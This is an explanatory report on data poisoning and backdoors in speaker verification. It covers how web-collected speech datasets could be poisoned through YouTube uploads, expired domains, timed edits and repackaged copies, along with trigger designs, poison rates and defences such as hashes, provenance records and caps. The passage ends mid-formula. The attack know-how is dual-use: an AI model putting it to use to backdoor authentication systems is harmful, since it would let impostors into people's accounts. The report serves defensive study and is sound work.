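# Data poisoning in speaker verification and the detection of poisoned training data

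## How speaker verification is trained and used, and what poisoning means

Speaker verification automatically checks whether a voice recording comes from one claimed person. Banks use it on telephone lines, phones use it for unlocking, and smart speakers use it to tell household members apart. A new user first supplies a few recordings, which is called enrolment. At each later login, the system compares a new recording with the enrolled ones and accepts or rejects the speaker. It makes this comparison with a neural network that developers train on speech from thousands of other people, much of it taken from the web.

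Data poisoning means altering some of the training speech or its labels so that the finished model makes errors the attacker wants. Security researchers have studied it mainly on image and text models, and Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) call it underexplored in audio in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*. The usual experiments also fit speaker verification poorly, because the people whose voices the system checks are normally absent from the training data.

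### One recording, step by step

When a customer speaks for two seconds, the software cuts the sound into about 200 overlapping frames, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the previous one. For each frame, it measures the energy in a few dozen frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch, and takes the logarithm. *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification* (Wan, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2017) used 40 bands. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) used 80, which turns two seconds of speech into a grid of about 16,000 numbers.

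The network turns this grid into an embedding, a much shorter list of numbers (256 in the model that Wan and colleagues built for unrestricted speech). After training, two embeddings point in nearly the same direction if they come from the same person and in different directions if they don't. Ideally, the words, the microphone and the room don't affect the embedding.

Write f(x) for the embedding of a recording x. When a user enrols with n recordings x₁ … xₙ, the system stores their average, the voiceprint v:

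v = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

At login it computes the cosine similarity between the new embedding and the voiceprint, a score from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two point the same way, and compares the score with a threshold T:

accept if cos(f(x), v) > T

*Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure this way, and most deployed designs are variations on it. Setting the threshold T is a policy choice, because impostors get in if it is too low and customers are locked out if it is too high.

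Neither formula refers to anybody in the training set. Those people affect the decision only through f.

### Two families of training loss

During training each recording, or utterance, carries a label that names its speaker. The training loss is a number that measures how badly the current network fits the labels, and training adjusts the network to lower it. Many of the losses in use share one shape. Let y be the speaker on the label and let S_k be a score for how well the utterance fits speaker k. Then

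loss = −S_y + log Σ_k exp(S_k)

The loss falls when the score for the labelled speaker rises and the scores for all other speakers drop. The families differ in what they compare the utterance with.

Classification losses compare the embedding f(x) with a stored vector W_k for each training speaker, so that S_k = s · cos(f(x), W_k) with a fixed scale s. The sum in the loss runs over every speaker in the training set, or 5,994 people for VoxCeleb2, a collection of YouTube speech used in much academic work. Current versions also subtract a margin from the labelled speaker's cosine (or add one to the angle), so that a barely correct answer still adds to the loss and each person's embeddings cluster more tightly. When training ends, developers discard the vectors W_k and keep f.

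Metric-learning losses compare utterances with each other and store no such vectors. The triplet loss takes two utterances from one speaker and one from another, and penalises the network unless the matching pair is closer than the mismatched pair by a set margin. Wan and colleagues' GE2E loss compares each utterance with speaker averages: S_k = w · cos(f(x), c_k) + b. Here c_k is the average embedding of speaker k's utterances in the current batch, excluding x, and training also sets w and b. Averaging the utterances corresponds to enrolment, and comparing x with the average corresponds to login.

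The two families of loss differ little in accuracy. Chung, Huh and colleagues (2020), in *In defence of metric learning for speaker recognition*, compared losses under identical conditions, using over 20,000 GPU-hours. On one of their networks, the best classification loss gave an equal error rate (a measure of mistakes, defined below) of 2.36%, and the best loss based on speaker averages gave 2.21%, though plain classification without a margin gave 5.82%. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, tested a loss from each family on ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker network, and both gave 1.47%.

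A false label acts differently in the two families of loss, though. Under a classification loss, it pulls the utterance towards the wrong speaker's vector W_k, which reflects every utterance given that label throughout training. Under GE2E, the mislabelled utterance also enters the average used as the reference for that speaker's other utterances. Wan and colleagues used ten utterances per speaker in a batch, so one bad utterance has a noticeable weight. Chung and colleagues got their best result with two per speaker, in which case one bad utterance can be the entire reference for that step. We can't tell from the formulas alone which family tolerates poison better, since a large effect in one step may matter little after thousands of others.

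### How accurate a clean system is

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that a verification system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Raising the threshold T lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal.

The standard test for speaker verification is VoxCeleb1-O, which is built from YouTube videos of celebrities. It has 40 speakers and 37,611 pairs of recordings, according to *Interpolating Speaker Identities in Embedding Space for Data Expansion* (2025), and the system must decide whether the two recordings in each pair come from the same speaker. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports error rates of 8.8% for i-vectors, the statistical method that preceded neural networks, and 0.8%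 for ECAPA-TDNN. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, reached 0.12%, or about 45 wrong decisions in the whole test, by adapting a network of roughly 600 million parameters that had already been trained on 4.5 million hours of unlabelled audio. The same model scored 0.55% on VoxCeleb1-H, a harder list of pairs.

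These figures describe one kind of speech under good conditions. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov report 0.29% error for their largest model on full recordings. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) tested the public version of ReDimNet2 on random four-second windows and got 1.6%, though they did not isolate how much of the gap comes from the shorter audio. Error rises far more when the speech itself changes. In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) tested 18 public models under 11 kinds of conditions, including distant microphones, whispering, overlapping talkers and recordings made years apart. The best model, built on the same w2v-BERT 2.0 network that Li and colleagues used, averaged 9.96%. When enrolment and test speech came from different genres, the strongest systems had error rates of around 26–27%.

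The equal error rate is also measured at a threshold that a bank would probably not choose. The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, calls for error rates at a stated operating point, as Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) note in *Beyond ROC-AUC*. They fixed the false acceptance rate at 1 in 1,000. At that rate, ECAPA-TDNN, which has an equal error rate of 0.9%, still accepted 94.9% of genuine pairs. An older network, x-vector, accepted only 45.3%, although its equal error rate of 8.4% sounds usable.

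Poisoning experiments start from weaker models than today's best. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025) report an equal error rate of 2.38% on VoxCeleb1-O for their clean baseline. Zhai and colleagues trained on only 500 VoxCeleb speakers to save computation, and their clean models have equal error rates of 11.3% and 12.0% on held-out VoxCeleb speech. An attack that added half a percentage point would go unnoticed at those rates but would be obvious in a model with a rate of 0.12%.

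### Where untrusted audio gets in

Audio from outside can change a verification system's later behaviour at three places.

- **The training set.** Whoever alters it changes f, and with it the decisions for every user of every product built on that model. Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit the training data but has no information about enrolment and no control over the training process.
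- **Enrolment.** Here f stays as it was and the attacker changes one person's v. If the user enrols with five recordings, one substituted recording makes up a fifth of the average.
- **Voiceprint updates.** A system may fold recordings from later successful logins into v, to keep up with an ageing voice or a new phone. One wrongly accepted recording then shifts the voiceprint, and the shift makes the next false acceptance easier.

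Kamel and colleagues describe training-set poisoning as two nested optimisation problems. The unsuspecting developer solves the inner one by choosing the network that minimises the ordinary training loss on clean and altered data together. The attacker solves the outer one by choosing the altered data so that the resulting network serves the attacker's goal, with a limit on how much data can be changed. Because the developer follows a normal training procedure, nothing in the training code will look wrong.

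Replaying a recorded voice at login, or cloning a voice with a speech synthesiser, differs from poisoning because it leaves f and v unchanged and tries to produce audio that an unpoisoned model accepts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and lists "evasion" of a finished model separately from poisoning. The distinction matters to defenders because detectors of fake speech look for traces of loudspeakers or synthesis. A poisoned model may accept a live person with the wrong voice and a particular background noise, and that recording may contain neither trace.

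That noise is a trigger. A backdoor is a rule the network learns from poisoned data, with no visible effect until a trigger is present. Most poisoning research on speaker models is about backdoors, and nearly all of that research is on a task other than verification.

### Identification is the easier target

Speaker identification determines which person on a fixed list of known speakers is talking. In its usual closed-set form, the training data includes everyone on the list, and the model has an output for each person. An attacker can add a trigger to other people's recordings and label them all as one target speaker. Training then links the trigger to that speaker's output. The same method is used to poison image classifiers, and closed-set identification is still the common setting for attacks on speaker models. *GDBack* (2026), for example, assumes this setting and uses one target speaker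 for all the poisoned samples.

Verification is an open-set task. The person whom the attacker wants to impersonate typically enrols after training, so the training data has no label for that person and the model has no output to which the attacker could tie a trigger. The attacker instead needs triggered recordings to produce voiceprints close to one that does not exist yet. Fortier and colleagues therefore distinguish the *target*, the training speaker whose label the attacker uses, from the *victim*, the enrolled person whom the attacker wants to impersonate.

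To measure the difference, they poisoned VoxCeleb2 with 20 clicking sounds, each tied to its own target, and trained an ECAPA-TDNN network. In identification, the triggers produced the intended target in 75.4% of attempts on average, while accuracy on clean recordings fell only from 92.17% to 91.56%. They then used the same poisoned model for verification, choosing the enrolled speaker whose voice was most similar to each target as the victim, and the success rate was mostly below 20%. A high success rate in an identification study is therefore good evidence that a network can learn a trigger, but weak evidence that anyone can use it to get into a stranger's account.

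The percentages in this experiment are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong decision. Fortier and colleagues count each trial as an attempt. Zhai and colleagues play 20 triggers one after another against each enrolled speaker and record a success if any of them passes. This favors the attacker, since a real login would probably lock after a few failures. A clean model can also accept some triggers by chance (up to 4.0% in their tests), so only the excess over that rate is due to the poisoning. Both groups set the threshold T to balance the two kinds of error. A system that allows one false acceptance in 1,000 has a higher T, and the same attack would have a lower success rate against it.

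Poison rates need similar care because studies define them differently. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a backdoor study on speech classifiers, divides altered samples by all training samples. Other work reports the share altered among only the speakers the attacker chose, which can be a much higher number. In their smallest attack, with one target, Fortier and colleagues altered 20% of the segments of 250 speakers. Those speakers were about 4% of the 5,994 in the set, so the attack altered only 1,062 of 124,459 training segments, or 0.85%. It still succeeded in 97.49% of identification attempts. The 20-target version also altered 20% of each chosen speaker's segments, but it chose 5,000 speakers, so it required control over 16.63% of the whole training set. Its success rate against verification still mostly stayed below 20%.

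## How web-collected speech enters a training set, and who can alter it

Poisoning experiments usually start with the altered recordings already in the training set. When speech is collected from the web, an attacker must first get the recordings past software that chooses the videos, assigns the speaker labels and discards much of what it downloads.

### From a list of names to a million utterances

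*VoxCeleb2* (Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman, 2018) describes a fully automatic pipeline for building the dataset of the same name. The pipeline starts from the roughly 9,000 people in VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, and removes anyone who also appears in two sets used for testing. An outsider cannot influence this list of people.

Their software then searched YouTube for each name plus the word "interview" and downloaded the top 100 videos. An outsider can add a video to the dataset at this step, because anyone can upload one with a celebrity's name in the title. The upload has to rank among the first 100 results, which is presumably hard if the name is a film star's and easier if it is a little-known athlete's. None of the later steps checks who uploaded the video.

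Next, a face detector found the faces in every frame, and a recognition network trained on VGGFace2 identified which of them belonged to the named person. This should catch a video of somebody else under a misleading title, but it can't catch a real interview that someone has uploaded again with altered sound, because the check uses only the images.

Another network, SyncNet, compared the mouth movements with the soundtrack and dropped clips in which the visible person wasn't the one speaking. A stranger's voice dubbed over footage of the celebrity should fail this test. A faint sound added to the original speech would probably pass, since the speech still matches the lip movements and the pipeline keeps noisy clips on purpose.

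The last filter removed duplicates. It converted each clip into 1,024 numbers and treated two clips of the same speaker as identical if the distance between them was below a small threshold. It also found copies that people had trimmed differently. An altered copy of an interview may or may not fall under the threshold. If it does, the published rule is only to remove one of the two, without specifying which. After filtering, 1,092,009 utterances from 145,569 videos remained for training, or about 7.5 per video.

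*VoxCeleb2* gives no error rates for these checks, but *VoxCeleb* (2017), which describes the smaller, earlier dataset, does. On standard benchmarks, both checks accepted only correct clips, but the face check rejected 27% of the correct clips and the speaking check rejected 39%. Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman then loosened the thresholds for VoxCeleb2 because they meant it mainly for training. Perfect precision on a benchmark is also a poor guide to performance on forged video, where a forger can combine the right face and well-synchronised lips with any voice.

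### When the uploader supplies the reference face

Because the number of celebrities is limited, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected speech from ordinary YouTube users for *VoxBlink2*. The dataset contains 9,904,382 utterances from 111,284 speakers, about nine times as many utterances and nearly nineteen times as many speakers as VoxCeleb2.

No photograph collection covers these people, so the pipeline uses each account's profile picture. It finds accounts through keywords in 18 languages, keeps those with a photograph of the user, and downloads one minute from each of over six million videos. It compares the faces in the videos with the profile picture, samples up to ten faces per person, favoring close matches, and trains a face classifier on about 200,000 of them. That classifier labels the footage. Two other models extract the stretches in which the visible person is speaking and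 remove overlapping voices.

The account holder therefore supplies both the reference face and the footage the software compares with it. An attacker can become a new training speaker by opening an account and talking to the camera, without having to outrank a celebrity's real interviews or forge a face. The recordings will be correctly labeled and can contain any background sound the attacker chooses. Placing a recording under another person's label is much harder, because each account counts as a separate speaker.

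A mismatch between face and voice can still go undetected. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2023) manually checked *VoxBlink*, the dataset's smaller predecessor, and found that some users were only lip-syncing. To make a cleaner subset, they scored how similar each speaker's recordings sound, how similar the faces look and how much of the audio is music, and required at least five utterances. This left 18,381 of 38,065 speakers. The voice score should detect an account that mixes several voices. But because it compares recordings only within a speaker, it would miss an account that always borrows the same voice, or two accounts that borrow the same one.

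Developers have good reason to accept such data anyway, because it can make speaker verification more accurate. Lin, Cheng and colleagues trained a network on VoxCeleb2 alone and got an equal error rate of 0.606% on VoxCeleb1-O. When they trained it on VoxBlink2 first and then on VoxCeleb2, the rate fell to 0.340%.

Pipelines from 2026 differ mainly in how much people do by hand. *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* (2026) still begins with a YouTube search for a name plus "interview", "talk" or "podcast", but a person confirms that the right speaker is talking. *VieSpeaker* (2026), a Vietnamese set, skips face checks so that it can include radio and podcasts. Its makers choose the playlists themselves, which excludes unknown uploaders, and their software identifies the speakers from video descriptions and transcripts. The owner of a chosen channel writes its video descriptions and so has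 some influence over the labels.

### How many labels are wrong by accident

Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman inspected a significant subset of VoxCeleb2 by hand and found very few wrong labels. Later estimates of the error rate are higher. Qin, Li and colleagues (*Simple Attention Module based Speaker Verification with Iterative noisy label detection*, 2021) compared each utterance with the same speaker's other videos and rejected utterances that sounded too different. Two rounds removed 17,697 and then 10,646 utterances, together 2.6% of the set. Shen, Gao and colleagues (*CEC*, 2024) used another method and reported results consistent with that figure.

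Neither group counted errors by hand across the whole set. When Shen and colleagues listened to the recordings their filter had wrongly flagged in a smaller test set, they found crying, laughing, screaming and whispering, all correctly labelled. Some of the 2.6% may be similar speech.

*Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018) reports a definite error in *VoxCeleb2*, which contains speech of Tarja Halonen, a former president of Finland, under the name of the talk-show host Conan O'Brien. O'Brien had a running joke about how much he looks like her, so the face network probably caused the mistake.

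*The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) examined the test pairs that every top system of 2022 and 2023 got wrong. Of the 16 pairs labelled as coming from one speaker, 12 were mislabelled. Four came from different people with the same name. The other eight came from siblings of a celebrity, in videos that had the celebrity's name in the title, and had passed both automatic and manual checks. The 12 errors are 0.006% of the 208,008 pairs, but the competition's organisers didn't check the pairs that the systems had answered in line with the labels.

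Lin, Cheng and colleagues manually checked 50 randomly chosen speakers in VoxBlink2 and report 92% accuracy, compared with 72% for the original VoxBlink. If this means that 46 of the 50 speakers were labelled correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. Even at 97% accuracy, thousands of the dataset's 111,284 speakers would be wrongly labelled.

Accidental errors do little damage. Removing the 28,343 suspicious utterances lowered Qin and colleagues' equal error rate only from 0.73% to 0.67%. A deliberate attack can do far more damage by altering fewer utterances. Fortier and colleagues' successful one-target attack altered 1,062 video segments, or about 8,000 utterances at 7.5 per segment, less than a third of the number Qin and colleagues removed. A low rate of label errors is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a dataset.

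### Buying expired addresses and timing edits

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could place altered samples in a public dataset without access to its maintainers' computers.

Split-view poisoning changes data after a dataset is indexed but before a user downloads it. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the name expires, and whoever buys it can serve any image at the old address while the caption in the list stays the same. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

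| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face (faces) | 2015 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
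| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

Datasets become easier to poison as they age, but COYO-700M could already be poisoned when it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired by then. To test whether poisoning such a small share of a dataset matters, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of cases. They also searched two datasets for signs of real attacks of this kind and found none.

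Frontrunning poisoning relies on timing. Volunteers usually revert vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, and an edit that is live at the moment of the snapshot stays in that snapshot for good. The software that makes the snapshots visits articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict when it will reach article *i*:

expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time it reached *i* last time − start of the last snapshot)

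The prediction was usually accurate to within about 30 minutes. Roughly a third of the reversions took more than an hour, which leaves an attacker enough time to make an edit. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. These estimates leave out bans and limits on editing speed, so a real attacker would poison fewer articles.

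After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The downloading tool behind about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged can now check these hashes. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper were released without hashes.

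### The same routes on a video platform

Carlini and colleagues measured image and text datasets, and speech from YouTube differs from these in ways that mostly help the defender. The official VoxCeleb page, hosted by KAIST, lists video addresses with the start and end of each utterance. A developer who downloads from that list is exposed to changes made after it was compiled, just like the user of an image list. However, all the addresses belong to YouTube, so an attacker cannot buy the domain and would have to own the channel or break into its account.

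The owner of a YouTube video has few ways to alter it after upload. YouTube gives every new upload a new address, so the owner can't put a different video at the old one. Owners can delete a video, trim it or change some of its sound. Trimming may matter for VoxCeleb, because its list locates each utterance by its position in the video. If the owner cuts the first minute, the same position holds different words, perhaps spoken by the interviewer.

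Expired domains can still do harm indirectly. Many podcasts sit on their own websites, and a speech dataset that lists those addresses has the same weakness as LAION-400M. The face network that checked labels for the first VoxCeleb was trained on VGG Face, which is partly for sale, as the table above shows. That network predates Carlini and colleagues' description of the attack, but a team that downloads VGG Face today to rebuild the pipeline could train its label checker on an attacker's pictures.

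Frontrunning depends on a public collection schedule and on moderators who would otherwise remove the change. VoxCeleb2 had neither, since its makers collected it once. An attacker on YouTube doesn't need to time the upload, because an interview with slightly altered sound breaks no obvious rule and can stay online for years. The hard part is getting enough uploads through the search and the face check.

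An average video contributes 7.5 utterances to VoxCeleb2, or 0.0007% of the set. The attack on speaker verification in *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) needed a poison rate of 15% to succeed every time, and at 3% it succeeded in about half of attempts. If the rate is read as a share of the whole set, poisoning 3% of VoxCeleb2 would mean altering around 32,800 utterances, or everything from 4,400 videos. In VoxBlink2, it would take about 3,300 average accounts.

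Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker instead publishes either a complete poisoned dataset, for instance one with accents missing from a company's own data, or a trained model that already contains the backdoor. The attack by Fortier and colleagues also fits a publisher better than an uploader, because it needs altered audio paired with the wrong speaker's label, and a YouTube user doesn't write the labels.

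People who redistribute existing datasets can also alter them. Academic Torrents' *voxceleb* page offers a copy of VoxCeleb, with a note that the original creators no longer give access, although the official page still takes requests for the audio and video files. Nothing suggests that anyone has altered this copy, but whoever repackages a dataset can change recordings and labels together without having to get past a search engine or face check. This makes an attack that needs wrong labels much easier than it would be through YouTube.

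### What hashes, fixed copies, records and caps can stop

**File hashes** detect any change made after the maintainer computed them, but not poisoning that was already in the recording. They also reject harmless changes. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a 2018 image set again in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Hashing whole YouTube videos would probably work no better, because YouTube re-encodes them and serves several versions. More tolerant fingerprints exist, but an attacker can change a file's content while keeping its fingerprint. The checksums on the VoxCeleb page cover only the lists of addresses, not the audio that developers download from YouTube.

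Distributing a fixed copy of the extracted audio avoids the problem, because everyone trains on the same files. The copy only helps if it comes from the maintainer or matches the maintainer's hash, and it still contains any poison present when the audio was collected. Copyright and privacy often prevent redistribution. *VieSpeaker*, for example, leaves its recordings on the original platform.

A waiting period is easy to add where moderators exist. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and then applied the corrections made during that day, it would catch 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%. On YouTube, a delay would catch only uploads that somebody reports or removes.

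**Provenance records** show where each utterance came from. *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* keeps the video's identifier, title, channel name and upload date. A developer can use such records to remove everything from a channel that turns out to be malicious, or to notice that clips of forty celebrities all came from one new account, but the records block nothing by themselves. A hijacked channel with a ten-year history would not look suspicious.

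**Caps** limit how much any one source can contribute. If a dataset has N utterances and takes at most k from each source, an attacker with m sources controls at most

m · k / N

of it. With k = 89, the average per account in VoxBlink2, an attacker needs about 111 accounts to reach 0.1% of the set. The cap has to apply to the uploader. *The Public Discourse Corpus (PDC)* caps the videos per speaker, which balances the data but wouldn't restrain one channel that posts clips of many speakers. Caps also fail against anyone patient enough to run a hundred accounts, and they offer little protection if an attack works at rates as low as the 0.00025% in the image experiment.

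A developer who wants the most protection for the least work should probably start with a fixed copy of the dataset from the original maintainer and a hash of every audio file. This blocks attacks through repackaged datasets, where an attacker has the most freedom. It does not remove poison that was already on YouTube when the dataset was collected, which can only be found by examining the recordings or the trained model.

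### Legal duties and who still sells the technology

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, names data poisoning and requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data or pre-trained components. Annex III lists remote biometric identification as high-risk but exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so an ordinary voice login isn't high-risk merely because it is biometric. The exemption no longer applies if a company uses the same network to pick one speaker out of a crowd at a distance.

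The duty isn't in force yet, even for systems on the list. An amending regulation was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the date for stand-alone systems under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. EU data-protection law already treats voiceprints as sensitive data and requires appropriate security for them, but has no specific rule on poisoned training sets.

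NIST's digital identity guideline SP 800-63B, which US federal agencies follow, accepts a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or a security key, so a voice match over the telephone is not enough on its own. The rule predates most work on poisoned speaker models, but it limits what an attacker can do with a backdoor, because they would still need the victim's device.

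Many banks have relied on voice to authenticate customers by telephone. Guo and colleagues listed HSBC, Chase and Navy Federal Credit Union among those that did so in 2023. Microsoft has since set 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for speaker recognition on Azure, and Amazon announced that support for Amazon Connect Voice ID would end on 20 May 2026. A cloud customer who replaces such a service with a public model then depends on that model's training data, which is very often VoxCeleb2.

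## The kinds of training-data poisoning and what each needs to work

In published experiments on data other than speech, the amount of altered data needed to do harm ranges from a single sample to a tenth of the training set or more. Much of that variation comes from differences in the attacker's goal, who writes the labels, and what the attacker knows about the model.

### Goals, labels and knowledge

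Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST (2025) divides poisoning attacks by goal. *Availability* poisoning makes the model worse for everyone. In speaker verification, it would raise the equal error rate until the system was useless. *Targeted* poisoning changes the decision on a few inputs the attacker picked in advance, such as one recording of the attacker's own voice, and leaves other decisions unchanged. *Backdoor* poisoning changes the decision on any input that contains the trigger. The attacker must act twice, first on the training data and later on the recording at login.

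Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the labels are correct, regardless of the attacker's goal. In dirty-label poisoning, the altered samples have the wrong label, which for speech means the wrong speaker. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are right and the attacker changes only the recordings. An attacker who uploads videos to YouTube can usually carry out only clean-label poisoning, because the collection software assigns the labels.

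According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more altered samples. A likely reason is that the network can fit a correct label by learning the speaker's voice, with little reliance on the trigger. When the label is wrong, the trigger is the only thing in the recording that predicts it.

Image researchers normally require clean-label alterations to be too faint for a human reviewer to notice. Alterations to speech collected from the web can be less subtle. The VoxCeleb2 software took its labels from faces and checked them against lip movements, and nobody listened to most of the clips, so an altered recording could sound obviously odd and still enter the dataset under the right name.

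NIST also distinguishes attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its training data, a black-box attacker knows almost nothing, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Gray-box is a reasonable assumption for speaker verification. The design of ECAPA-TDNN and the list of VoxCeleb2 videos are both public, so an attacker can train a similar model. The attacker wouldn't know the real model's random starting weights or what private data the developer added.

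### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Kamel and colleagues also write the nested problems of the developer and the attacker as formulas. Let D be the clean training data, P the altered samples, and θ the weights of the network. The developer trains as usual:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises Σ loss(x, y; θ) over all samples in D and P

The attacker chooses P, knowing that the developer will do this:

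choose P to maximise A(θ*(P)), with |P| ≤ ε · |D|

Here ε limits how much the attacker can alter, and A measures how well the trained model achieves the attacker's goal. For general damage, A is the error on ordinary test data. For an attack that aims to cause an error on one chosen input, A is the model's confidence in the wrong answer for that input. For a backdoor, A is the attack's average success over many inputs that contain the trigger.

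In speaker verification, the natural choice for A is cos(f(x), v), the similarity between the attacker's recording x and the victim's voiceprint v. The voiceprint often doesn't exist yet when the attacker has to choose P, so the attacker would have to estimate it from public recordings of the victim, if there are any, or target voices in general.

An attacker cannot practically solve the problem exactly for a deep network, because checking whether a small change to one sample helps would mean calculating its effect on every later training step. The best-known attacks differ mainly in how they avoid this calculation.

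### General damage

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) studies the support vector machine, which is simple enough to need no such shortcut. This model separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on the training points near it or on the wrong side of it. If one of these points moves a little, the best boundary usually shifts smoothly, and a formula gives the size and direction of the shift.

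The attacker copies a point from one class and labels it as the other. The attacker then moves the point in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the error on a separate set of examples, and refits the model after every step. With 100 training images of handwritten digits, adding one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the point's label without moving it raised the error rate much less.

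These numbers come from individual example runs, and results varied a lot between runs. The attacker also knew the learning algorithm and the entire training set. Biggio and colleagues call knowing the training set generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker would use similar data instead.

One point in 101 is about 1% of the training data, and a machine fitted to 100 images is fragile. Deep networks trained on a million recordings seem to tolerate careless errors at that rate, since Qin and colleagues got only a small gain from cleaning VoxCeleb2.

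Attacks meant to damage speech models have also required altering a large share of the training data. Kamel and colleagues describe WaveFuzz, a clean-label attack from 2022 on models that use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the energy in each frequency band. WaveFuzz changes recordings in ways that distort the coefficients but make little difference to human listeners. The attacker has to alter at least 10% of the training data, and the effect is weaker on stronger networks. In SyntheticPop, an attack from 2025, the attacker adds artificial pops to training recordings to fool a system that uses the pop of a speaker's breath as evidence of a live person. Altering 20% of the data reduced accuracy from 69% to 14%, but the attacker knew fully how the system processes audio.

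Developers would easily notice a loss of accuracy on that scale when testing before release. Availability poisoning could sabotage a product, but it is a poor way to get into somebody's account.

### Backdoors with wrong labels

Backdoors avoid that problem because the model still works well on ordinary inputs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built the first widely known backdoors for neural networks in *BadNets* (2017). They added a small mark to copies of training images, gave the copies the label they wanted the mark to produce, and trained on the result.

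BadNets tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one handwritten digit as another. The backdoored network gave the intended wrong answer on at least 99.9% of marked images, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Marked copies amounting to 10% of the training images were enough. For road signs, the mark was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified over 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it on it as a speed limit, with 95% confidence.

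Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker is a company the customer has paid to train the model. For some of the digit attacks, they had to change training settings such as the batch size to get training to converge. An attacker who can only edit the data can't change those settings.

The later audio paper *GDBack* shows that an attacker can succeed by controlling only the training recordings, at least when the system identifies speakers from a fixed list. The trigger is a filter that delays some frequencies slightly more than others, ideally without changing their loudness. In the experiments, the attacker filtered 5% of the training recordings and relabelled them as one target speaker. With 251 speakers to choose from, the system identified filtered speech as the target in 97% of attempts, averaged across two datasets and three network designs. Speech-recognition software transcribed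 the filtered speech almost as well as the original, with a word error rate of 6.73% compared with 6.48%.

One of the *BadNets* experiments is closer to speaker verification. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US road signs, as a user might download it, and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The early layers could still detect the trigger, even though retraining had replaced the layers that produced the answers.

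Developers of speaker verification do something similar when they discard the vectors W_k after training and keep f. The Swedish result suggests that f could keep a trace of the trigger. It doesn't show whether the trace would lead to a person the attacker chose, because the experiment counted any wrong answer as a success. Fortier and colleagues did measure this on speech, and their triggers worked far less often in verification than in identification.

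### One chosen error with correct labels

Targeted clean-label attacks need no trigger, and the attacker never touches a label. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a method called feature collision. The attacker picks a target image t, say a particular fish, and wants the finished model to call it a dog. The attacker then takes an ordinary picture b of a dog and computes an altered version p:

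p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

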